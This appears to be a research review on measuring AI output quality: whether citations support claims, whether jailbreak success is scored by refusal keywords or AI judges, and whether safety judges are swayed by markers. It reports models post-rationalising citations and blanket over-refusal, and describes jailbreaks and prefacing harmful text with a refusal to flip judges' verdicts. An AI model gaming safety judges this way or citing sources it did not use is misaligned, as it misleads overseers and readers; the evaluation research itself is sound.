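| Omitted | No source addresses it | 7.0% |

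The last step is to combine the verdicts. Xu and colleagues count the first two labels as supported, which gives 89.0% of claims, but only 41.9% of the summaries had every claim supported. Either figure could be reported as the headline result. If unsupported claims were spread at random, only about 22% of summaries with 13 claims would have none, so the unsupported claims probably cluster in some of the summaries.

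### Entailment, citation recall and citation precision

Many automated checks test for support with an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). "In this trial, ibuprofen raised patients' blood pressure" entails "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure", but not "Ibuprofen causes strokes". The model is supposed to ignore whether either text is true. ALCE uses an entailment model called TRUE, which has 11 billion parameters and was trained on labelled text pairs.

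Gao and colleagues write the model as a function $\phi(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$ that equals 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. Suppose that statement $s_i$ cites the set of passages $C_i$. Its citation recall is 1 if it has at least one citation and

$$\phi(\text{concat}(C_i),\, s_i) = 1$$

where $\text{concat}$ joins the passages into one text. Otherwise its recall is 0. The recall of an answer is the average over its statements, so it is the share of statements that their cited sources fully support.

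Citation precision applies to single citations. A citation $c_{i,j}$ is irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations can support it without help:

$$\phi(c_{i,j},\, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c_{i,j}\}),\, s_i) = 1$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. An answer's precision is the average over its citations. Two sources that each support the whole statement both count. Gao and colleagues allowed this redundancy because human writers often cite more than one source for an important claim.

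In a hypothetical answer about painkillers, four statements have six citations between them, labelled A to F.

| Statement | What the sources contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | A supports it | 1 | A: 1 |
| It can make the body retain salt | B supports it; C is about headaches | 1 | B: 1, C: 0 |
| It can weaken some blood-pressure drugs | D supports it; E is about fever | 1 | D: 1, E: 0 |
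| Paracetamol never affects blood pressure | F reports that it sometimes does | 0 | F: 0 |

A check that looks only for brackets scores this answer at 100%, because every statement has a bracketed citation. Three of the four statements have full support, so citation recall is 75%. Three of the six citations contribute, so citation precision is 50%.

Small changes to the sources show how the precision rule treats partial support. Suppose the second statement were "It can make the body retain salt and water". If B covered only salt and C only water, both would score 1 because the statement would need both for full support. If B covered both and C only water, C would score 0, even though a reader might find it useful. *ALiiCE* (2024), a proposal for finer-grained scoring, criticises ALCE for this. If F supported only half of the fourth statement, both the statement and the citation would still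 score 0.

The definition of precision can therefore change a score greatly. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored models with both ALCE's metrics and a revised version. In one set-up, GPT-3.5's precision was 39.5% by ALCE's definition and 72.3% by the revised one, while recall changed only from 23.7% to 26.1%.

A useless answer can also get a high citation score. Gao and colleagues submitted the best-matching passage as the answer, with a citation to itself, and got almost perfect citation scores. ALCE therefore also scores fluency and correctness. The copied passage scored poorly for fluency because it was unnaturally long, and its first two sentences alone left out too much of the correct answer.

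### Where support checks go wrong

ALCE's entailment model agreed with human judgements 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the lower accuracy on precision to the model's inability to recognise partial support, which tends to make ALCE's precision scores lower than those people give.

A checker's errors matter more when people use its scores to select answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one that the checker scored highest for citation recall. On one set of questions, this raised citation recall from 75.3% to 83.9% according to the checker, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% according to human annotators. Nearly half of the apparent gain came from answers that the checker had overrated. On a second set, most of the gain was real. Training that uses such a checker as a reward selects for high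 scores much more strongly than picking the best of four answers does.

Newer checkers are better at judging whether a source supports a claim. In the Google audit, a 2025 language model agreed with human annotators on 98 of 100 sampled claims, and was too generous on the other two. But only 40 of the 100 had been judged "clear" or "vague", the two verdicts that count as supported, which make up 89% of verdicts in the full audit. If one in 20 of the supported claims were really unsupported, the unsupported share would rise from 11.0% to about 15.5%. The annotators also used the same matched sources as the model, so their agreement does not rule out mistakes in fetching pages.

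Some facts in a summary never reach the judge. The model that split Google's summaries into claims rarely got a claim wrong, but it missed about 17% of the facts that annotators found. If one of those missed facts was unsupported, it would not count against the summary.

Numbers and dates can mislead a checker because a source may give the same figure for a different event. One summary stated that the 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. A cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the usual length of the show. The checker labelled the claim "vague", which counts as supported. The opposite error, marking a supported claim as unsupported, occurred with weather reports because their figures had often changed by the time the crawler fetched the page. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category counted as supported, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to this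 delay. They report accuracy by verdict, not by type of claim, so it is unclear how well the checker handles numbers in general.

Entailment models can also process only a limited amount of text at once. *ALiiCE* describes a case where the joined passages exceeded the limit, so the model could have missed the evidence or been thrown off by other text. ALCE reduces the problem by using 100-word passages. But deployed assistants cite whole web pages, and Onweller and colleagues check a page's relevance using only its first 5,000 characters.

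A checker can't see evidence behind a paywall. Xu and colleagues kept the visible part of 262 paywalled pages, fewer than 1% of the total, and acknowledge that they may have marked some claims as unsupported because the evidence was hidden. Social media had a larger effect. About 14% of the citations led to sites such as YouTube and Facebook, which the crawler skipped. If those pages supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the summaries that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

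### What support checks find in deployed systems

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) describes the SourceCheckup study, which put 1,200 medical questions to five leading models and checked more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 judged the pairs and agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Depending on the model, between about 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they gave. These failure rates are higher than they would be for single statements, because one unsupported statement is enough for a response to fail. If each response had ten statements, and each statement independently had a 93% chance of being supported, only about 48% of responses would pass.

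Magesh and colleagues also scored whole responses, but had legally trained people read them. They put 202 questions to three legal research tools between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim, so these rates include errors other than bad citations. A second reading of 48 responses matched the first in 85.4% of cases.

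Some of the errors would be hard to spot without reading the case. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a decision that had struck it down. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. These products have since changed, and LLRX's legal commentary *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the results to newer versions.

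Two studies of Google's AI Overviews from early 2026 differ on how many claims are supported by their sources. Xu and colleagues found that 89% were. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports 67%, based on 4,876 claims in 1,609 overviews. Oumi, an AI company, did the work at the request of the *New York Times*. In Oumi's study, about 91% of the overviews answered correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported.

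Much of the gap probably comes from how much of each source the checkers read. Google's citations often link to a specific passage on a page. Oumi compared the claims with those passages only, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full text of every cited page. Oumi's lower figure is therefore closer to what a reader would find by clicking a link and reading only the highlighted passage. The questions also differed, since Xu and colleagues used trending searches and Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that Google says contains errors and does not represent real searches. Oumi also sells tools for building models like the one it used as judge, and it checked that judge by hand on only 25 accurate overviews.

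A checker who tracks only accuracy can miss a decline in how many answers are supported by their sources. Oumi compared answers to 158 questions before and after Google changed the model behind its AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

Onweller and colleagues gave 130 research questions to research agents using 14 models. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts. The agents' results differed greatly from one test to another. Newer versions have since replaced many of these models.

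| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 ranked fourth among these five on whether its sources supported the facts, but a check that only opened the links would have ranked it first with a perfect score.

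Support also fell as the agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score for supported facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.0% to 57.9%. The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues think the models became overloaded with information. Some of the decline may come from the scoring, which compares each claim with one source at a time. A sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both, although ALCE would join the pages and pass it. An agent that reads more pages probably writes more such sentences. The judge also counts uncertain cases as failures.

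Another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, gives much higher figures. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, its scores for citation accuracy range from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so different questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The models and scoring rules also differed. A support rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the checker linked claims to sources, what text it read and how it treated doubtful cases.

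### Did the model use the source it cites?

A source can support a claim that the model did not get from it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the model also received the document and the document causally influenced the claim.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and gives it a document that names Berlin. The model may take the answer from the document, or it may generate the answer from its training and then look for a document that agrees. The output is the same and the citation is correct either way, but the citation is faithful only in the first case. Wallat and colleagues call the second behaviour post-rationalisation.

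Some systems are designed to add citations after the answer is written. In one of Gao and colleagues' set-ups, ChatGPT answered from memory, and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. The answers were almost as accurate as when the model had read the passages first, but citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6%. The support check therefore flagged most of the citations added afterwards, but it could not flag the rest because those passages did support the statements.

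One way to test whether a model relied on a cited document is to change the relevant fact in it, such as from Berlin to Bonn, and see whether the answer or the way the model reaches it changes. Wallat and colleagues propose this test but leave it for future work, because doing it properly would require more insight into the model's internal process. Their experiment instead tests whether the citations stay the same when an irrelevant document is added and the answer doesn't change.

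Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it questions that people had typed into a search engine, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited in its answer, typically about four tokens (word fragments) long, added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again with the altered document among the sources. In one case, when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited, among other sources, an article on Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address to which they had added the actor's name.

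Wallat and colleagues counted only the cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer.

| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant document that the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Document cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Citing an altered document could have been legitimate if the document still contained enough information to answer the question. To check this, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered document in cases where the model had cited it. The model produced the phrase again in 14% to 21% of these cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it received documents it had originally cited. Most of the altered documents therefore probably did not contain the claim, although the low rate for the original documents makes the comparison less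 clear.

The experiment is good evidence that the model sometimes cites a document because it contains the right words. The 57% applies only to documents the researchers had altered, so it does not show how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. In the Carl Weathers example, the model also cited the two documents it had cited before, and it may well have relied on them. The difference between 12% and 57% suggests that a matching phrase leads the model to cite a document mainly when the rest of the document is on the topic. The test covers only a compressed version of one model, and it assumes that adding a document does not change how the model reaches its answer.

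Correctness may be enough for a reader who opens every source, because the evidence is there whether or not the model used it. Faithfulness matters when a reader trusts an answer because it seems to come from a reputable source. If the model answered from memory, the quality of the source is no evidence that the model had good grounds for its answer. Wallat and colleagues suggest that models could cite their own memory in such cases.

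An outside auditor can check whether a credited page supports the claim, but usually not whether the model read it, because people outside the companies often cannot tell which documents a model received. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined 180 captures from ChatGPT's consumer interface, which exposed both its search results and its credited sources. Only five of the 604 credited addresses appeared among the 1,481 search results. Google's AI Overviews exposed only the list of references.

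## Does refusal wording show that a model withheld harmful help?

A stock refusal phrase is fairly good evidence that a model declined a request, but its absence doesn't reliably show that the model gave harmful help. Many safety tests have counted every answer without such a phrase as harmful, which can make their reported rates of harmful answers far too high.

### How the keyword check works

Researchers test a model's safety by sending it harmful requests, often with a *jailbreak*, a technique meant to bypass its safety training. They report the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack worked. The keyword check estimates this rate by searching each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It counts a response with a listed phrase as a refusal and any other response as a successful attack.

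In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) used such a check on 82 models from 24 providers. A response counted as a successful attack if it was at least ten characters long and contained none of 30 phrases, ignoring capitalization. Error messages and blocks by the provider counted as refusals. The check was free and instantaneous, an advantage with about 215,000 responses to label.

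The length rule removes empty responses but little else. A row of ten hash marks would still count as a successful attack.

### Errors in both directions

As with the answers about the neighbour's car, a keyword check can count a refusal in unlisted words as harmful help, and harmful help with a listed phrase as safe. In a hypothetical set of 100 responses, both errors occur:

| Response | Number | Check's label | Correct label |
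|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a listed phrase | 60 | Safe | Safe |
| Refusal without one | 15 | Harmful | Safe |
| Harmful answer with a listed phrase | 10 | Safe | Harmful |
| Harmful answer without one | 15 | Harmful | Harmful |

Comparing overall rates is a poor way to validate a keyword list, because wrong labels in opposite directions can cancel out. Here the check labels 30% of the responses harmful, close to the true figure of 25%, because most of its errors cancel. Yet 25 of the 100 labels are wrong, and half of the flagged responses are refusals. If 15 of the 25 harmful answers contained a listed phrase, the check would report exactly 25%, with 30 wrong labels.

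The errors may also stop cancelling out when the model changes. Suppose another model gives the same harmful answers but refuses more conversationally, so 45 of its 75 refusals contain no listed phrase. The check would then count 60% of its responses as harmful.

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, tested a list of 31 refusal phrases on 200 responses from 32 models to biosecurity prompts. Two annotators labelled each response as a refusal or as compliance, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The list caught 53 of the 94 refusals and missed 41, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. Only four of the 106 compliant responses contained a listed phrase, too few to offset the missed refusals. The compliance rate would be 71.5% by the phrase list and 57% by GPT-4o judging without examples, compared with 53% by the annotators' labels.

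These counts also show that the presence of a listed phrase is better evidence of refusal than its absence is of compliance. Of the 57 responses with a listed phrase, 93% were refusals, while 71% of the 143 without one were compliant.

Searching for dangerous words instead of refusals is also unreliable. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a harm score that adds points for words such as "harm", "illegal" and "address". A refusal that called the request "harmful and illegal" scored 30, while a dangerous answer that used none of the listed words would score 0. A successful attack could therefore lower the score by eliminating refusals that contained those words.

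### How far the reported rates can be off

Helm and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge 38,947 of their responses on whether each gave substantive help with the harmful request. The average attack success rate was 51.3% by keywords and 22.6% by the AI judge. The average gap per model was almost identical to the gap between these two averages, so the keyword rate was higher for nearly every model. Some of the gap may arise because about a tenth of the prompts in the full set were harmless controls, and the keyword check counts an ordinary answer to a control as a successful attack.

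The gap can be much wider for a single attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 harmful requests. One attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when judged by keywords, but in only 4 (2.7%) when an AI judge scored how specific and convincing the answers were. It ranked first of the eight by keywords and last by the AI judge's scores. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model, and 31 only restated the request.

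The opposite error also appears in their results. Another attack on one model succeeded on 46 of the 50 requests according to the keyword check and on all 50 according to the judge. For the other four requests, every response contained a listed phrase, but the judge rated at least one response to each as useful to an attacker. Nobody had validated this judge against human labels in this setting, so these figures show how much the two methods disagree, not how often each is wrong.

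Repeated attempts make false alarms worse. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of passing as a success, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts passes is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With a false alarm rate of 1%, 63% of requests would count as successes after 100 attempts, even if the model never gave harmful help. Nguyen and colleagues put each of the 50 requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times without a jailbreak. Every request produced at least one response without a listed phrase, so the success rate was 100% by the keyword check. It was 50% by the AI judge and about 42% by one researcher's informal reading. Some responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. But the lower figures suggest that many requests did eventually get a harmful answer, which a test with one attempt per request could miss.

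### From refusal to usefulness

Some researchers were already grading responses on a scale in 2023, but most studies of jailbreaks recorded only success or failure. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that an attacker wants useful information, and that a response can fail to provide any without refusing. Their StrongREJECT evaluator asks a language model whether the response refuses, and how specific and how convincing it is. The model gives the last two ratings from 1 to 5, and the evaluator rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The score is

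$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0 however much detail it contains. A response that doesn't refuse and receives a 4 for specificity and a 3 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A rambling answer with the lowest rating on both scales scores 0, the same as a refusal.

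To test the StrongREJECT evaluator, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from four models, and took the median rating as the truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored responses an average of 0.484 higher than people did, while StrongREJECT scored them only 0.012 higher. Keyword matching can only give a 0 or a 1, so it was bound to miss the middle of the scale, but its main problem was with responses that people considered completely harmless. It must have done worst on these, because its average error was 0.58 over all responses and 0.37 over those that people considered at least partly harmful.

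Keyword matching also ranked the attacks badly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it rated higher tended to be less effective by human judgment. StrongREJECT's ranking correlated at 0.85.

One likely reason is that jailbreaks make models less capable. Souly and colleagues tried 37 of them on Dolphin, a model that was unlikely to refuse because its developers had removed its safety training. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers less useful. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. A keyword check gives full marks to an attack that stops a model from refusing, even if the model's answers are incoherent.

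Toxic language was no better as a sign of harm. Harmful instructions can be written in neutral language, and OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags offensive or dangerous text, scored responses 0.161 too low on average.

### Six evaluators on the same responses

Developers of evaluators usually test them on their own data, which makes the results hard to compare. In September 2026, Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six of them on the same two collections of human-labelled responses:

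- HarmBench is a classifier trained to recognise harmful behaviour.
- JailbreakBench asks a language model for a single overall verdict.
- JailbreakRadar asks whether the response adds anything to the prompt, offers any of the requested help and stays on topic.
- StrongREJECT uses the formula above.
- JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.
- JailMeter picks out the relevant parts of the response before judging them.

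Mu used the same language model as judge for the last five, so that differences between them would come from their procedures.

The first collection, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses from four models, including refusals. Three annotators labelled each one as a failed, partly successful or successful attack, and Mu counted the last two labels as successes. JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of responses, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%. JADES also had the fewest false alarms, wrongly counting 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. JailbreakBench had the lowest F1 score, at 81.2% compared with 92.5% for JADES. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses.

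The second collection, JailMeter-Eva, is harder because it leaves out explicit refusals. It has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, and human labelers judged 73 of them successful attacks. Mu did not test a keyword check, but one would probably flag nearly all 330 as successful attacks, and about 78% of those flags would be wrong. The better evaluators did far better. The counts below are calculated from the rates Mu reports.

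| Evaluator | Responses flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 77 | 67 | 10 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT | 80 | 65 | 15 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 55 | 30 | 18 |

JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate on this collection, but an evaluator that never flagged anything would have been 78% accurate, because most of the attacks failed. JailbreakBench's estimate of the overall attack success rate was close to the true rate (26% compared with 22%) because many of its errors cancelled out, as in the example of 100 responses.

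JADES and StrongREJECT both break the judgement into parts, which Mu thinks may explain why they did better than evaluators that give a single verdict. The test is limited to two English collections, each from the developers of one of the evaluators. JADES did best on both, so its lead does not depend on its developers' own data. *JailMeter* (2026) reports an accuracy of 97.27% on JailMeter-Eva, but in Mu's test JailMeter ranked no higher than fourth on that collection. Mu used a different underlying model, which may account for some of the drop.

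### What a harmless control set exposes

An AI judge can behave much like a keyword check without anyone noticing. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in their own judge, which gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether an attack had succeeded. They gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. The judge labeled 61% to 70% of the harmless plain-text cases as successful attacks, depending on the model.

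For all four models, the judge's success rate on the harmful requests was within 0.01 of one minus the refusal rate. One model refused 92% of these requests, for example, and the judge reported a success rate of about 8%. A judge that recognised harm would report the same figure if every answer the model gave was harmful. Harmful requests alone therefore cannot show whether a judge is detecting harm or only the lack of a refusal.

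Harmless requests can test a judge of attack success because the right verdict is known in advance. An answer to a harmless request is not a successful attack, so every positive verdict is an error, and nobody has to label the responses. The harmless requests also need to share themes with harmful ones, because if they were all about cooking, a judge could pass the test by reacting to the topic.

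The models answered about 90% of the harmless requests, and the judge did not flag roughly a quarter of those answers, so it was not simply flagging every response that wasn't a refusal. Zhang and colleagues still considered it too unreliable to use and reported no attack success rates.

The same control set shows whether a model is refusing harmful requests in particular or refusing almost everything. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the *harm gap*:

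$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each $r$ is a refusal rate. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.82. When the researchers disguised the text of the requests, it refused 99% of both, and the gap fell to zero. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests and 30% of the disguised harmless ones, a gap of 0.61. A test that used only harmful requests would rate Llama as slightly safer, although it had stopped distinguishing between the two.

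Such a test can also miss an improvement. Zhang and colleagues compared checkpoints of Tülu 3, whose developers released one from each stage of post-training. Between the first and last stages, refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance. Refusals of disguised harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap grew from 0.20 to 0.46.

Even these refusal rates depend on how refusal is defined. The researchers told their refusal judge to count a response as a refusal if it merely repeated the request, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' keyword check counted such responses as successful attacks.

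### Where keyword checks remain defensible

Keyword checks work better for measuring false refusals, where a model declines a harmless request. Whether the model declined is often clear from its wording, and no one has to judge how harmful the response is. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of responses to XSTest, a set of prompts designed to reveal false refusals. A trained classifier called WildGuard agreed on 96.3%. Both figures exclude responses on which the human annotators disagreed, which were presumably harder to classify.

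A harm classifier can be the wrong tool for counting false refusals, because a polite refusal of a harmless request contains nothing harmful. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that one such classifier, Llama Guard 3, usually reported fewer false refusals than phrase matching did. The exception was a base model, for which phrase matching reported a rate of 0.4% and Llama Guard 3.2%. Base models have not learned the stock refusal phrases, so phrase matching is a poor way to detect their refusals.

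AI judges make mistakes about refusals that a keyword check might avoid. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge wrongly labelled 43 of 314 safe responses as unsafe. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative, so a keyword check would probably have labelled them correctly. Judges can also mislabel answers as refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, detected refusals with phrase matching and a small AI judge. It later estimated that 36.5% of the responses labelled as refusals contained an answer, but its main finding held after correcting for this.

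A keyword check may also be good enough for ranking many models. Helm and colleagues' two methods gave very different success rates, but their rankings of the models correlated at 0.87. Keyword checks are less reliable for ranking attacks, as the results from Souly and colleagues and from Nguyen and colleagues show. A plausible explanation is that models differ greatly in how often they refuse, which a keyword check can roughly measure, while attacks also differ in how much sense the answers make when the model doesn't refuse.

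Finally, a phrase list can serve as a first filter, with a judge reading only the responses that contain no listed phrase. On Quan and colleagues' 200 responses, the list would classify 57, four of them wrongly, and leave 143 for the judge. This saves money, but it works only as long as a refusal phrase remains good evidence of a refusal, which may change if training teaches a model to write the phrase and then help anyway.

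## Do AI judges and human readers look past the marker?

Many AI judges rate an answer as safer when it opens with an apology but is otherwise unchanged, although the apology barely affects some current judges' ratings. Fake sources have led judges to favor an answer in some experiments and to mark it down in others. People trust answers with citations more, and irrelevant citations seem to raise their trust about as much as supporting ones.

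### The perturbation experiment

Apologies and safety usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one a judge responds to. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gives the example of a data set in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. A judge that looked only for apologies could agree with most of the human labels, and the agreement would not show that it had ignored the content.

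A perturbation experiment separates the two. The researcher adds the marker to an answer, keeps the content fixed and asks the judge for a new verdict. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, write the condition for an unbiased judge as

$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

where $x$ is the question with its answer, $s$ the judge's score and $T$ a change that adds the marker but preserves the facts and the logic. If the average score moves, the marker moved it.

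AI judges also sometimes give different verdicts on the same input. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated their test, GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict on 5.7% of pairs, even with the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. An experiment therefore needs to show the judge the unchanged answer more than once. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting rate of disagreement the noise floor and counts a marker's effect only if it is clearly above that rate.

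Adding a marker may also change the content. A disclaimer adds a comment, but a refusal placed before harmful instructions contradicts them, so the result is arguably a different answer. This makes no difference when judging harm, because the full instructions are still there.

### An apology in front of the answer

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges from five model families. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Several older models answered them, which gave 2,303 pairs of answers. For each pair, the judges picked the safer answer or declared a tie, without explaining their choice.

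The researchers made five changes, which they call artifacts:

- an apology at the start that declines the request
- a reference to a fake authoritative source
- a closing offer to help with something else
- longer wording with the same meaning
- a swap of the order in which the judge sees the two answers

In the tie-detection test, the judge compares an answer with a copy of itself that contains the artifact. The right verdict is always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy wins minus the percentage it loses, so it runs from −100 to +100.

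The win-rate test is closer to how people use judges. The judge compares answers from two models, and the researchers record how often each model wins. They then add the artifact to every answer from one of the models and measure the change in its win rate in percentage points. For every artifact except position, they run the comparisons with the answers in both orders and average the results.

| Judge | Apology, tie test | Apology, win-rate test | Fake source, tie test | Fake source, win-rate test | Agreement with humans |
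|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −10 | −3 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −4 | −7 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −7 | −5 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −16 | −5 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | −19 | 0 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +2 | −1 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −4 | 0 | 70% |
| Mistral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −9 | −5 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −3 | −5 | 68% |
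| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −48 | −8 | 62% |

GPT-4 Turbo's score of +97 means that it called the version with the apology safer in at least 97% of comparisons. Command R went the other way and usually penalised the apology. Command R Plus almost always recognised the tie. (Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes the two Command models.)

The apology had a much smaller effect in the win-rate test, at most 15 points, as we would expect if the judges slightly prefer apologies. Suppose a judge rates safety from 0 to 100 and an apology adds one point. The text with the apology would then win every comparison between otherwise identical texts, for a tie-test score of +100, but the apology would change the verdict on two different answers only if they were within a point of each other. The tie test is good at revealing a preference, but the win-rate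 test is a better guide to how much it matters.

Fifteen points could still reverse a comparison between two models of similar safety. The test probably exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it adds an apology to every answer from one model, and real models differ less in how often they apologise.

Answer order had the largest effect in the win-rate test, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku, but an evaluator can cancel much of this by running every comparison in both orders. Apologies are harder to correct for, because removing them would also remove genuine refusals. Longer wording and the closing offer moved win rates by no more than two points. Other studies have found that judges favour long answers, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that the longer answers in those studies often had more content.

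Agreement with human annotators, the usual way to validate a judge, did not predict robustness. Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often and still had a score of +66 for apologies. Command R Plus was the least affected by artifacts overall but tied for the lowest agreement. Larger models agreed with people at least as often as smaller ones in most families, but they were not consistently more robust.

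Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into juries that decided by majority vote. For their best jury, they chose Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because some of these models' biases pointed in opposite directions. This jury was more robust than most single judges and agreed with people 70% of the time, but apologies and order still affected it. A jury can cancel biases only if its members do not share them, and nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology in the tie test.

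### Have newer judges fixed this?

Some judges have looked past the marker. Zhou, Ye and colleagues tested eight judges in 2026, including two classifiers that companies can use to filter harmful content. The judges labelled each answer as safe or unsafe without comparing it to another, so a marker could let harmful text through on its own. The test set contained 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals from a public benchmark.

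The researchers put a stock refusal in front of the harmful answers that each judge had correctly labelled unsafe, leaving the answers themselves unchanged. The table shows how often the verdict changed to safe.

| Judge | Flipped by a refusal | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
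| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Only the first two judges have a clear weakness here, and repeating the test does not remove it. When GPT-4o mini judged each altered answer three times and the majority verdict counted, the rate fell only to 18.2%. The added text also presented what followed as hypothetical, so the refusal may not be the only cause. Llama Guard 4 was more vulnerable to a preface that gave the text a legitimate purpose, which flipped 12.3% of its correct verdicts but only 1.0% of GPT-4o mini's.

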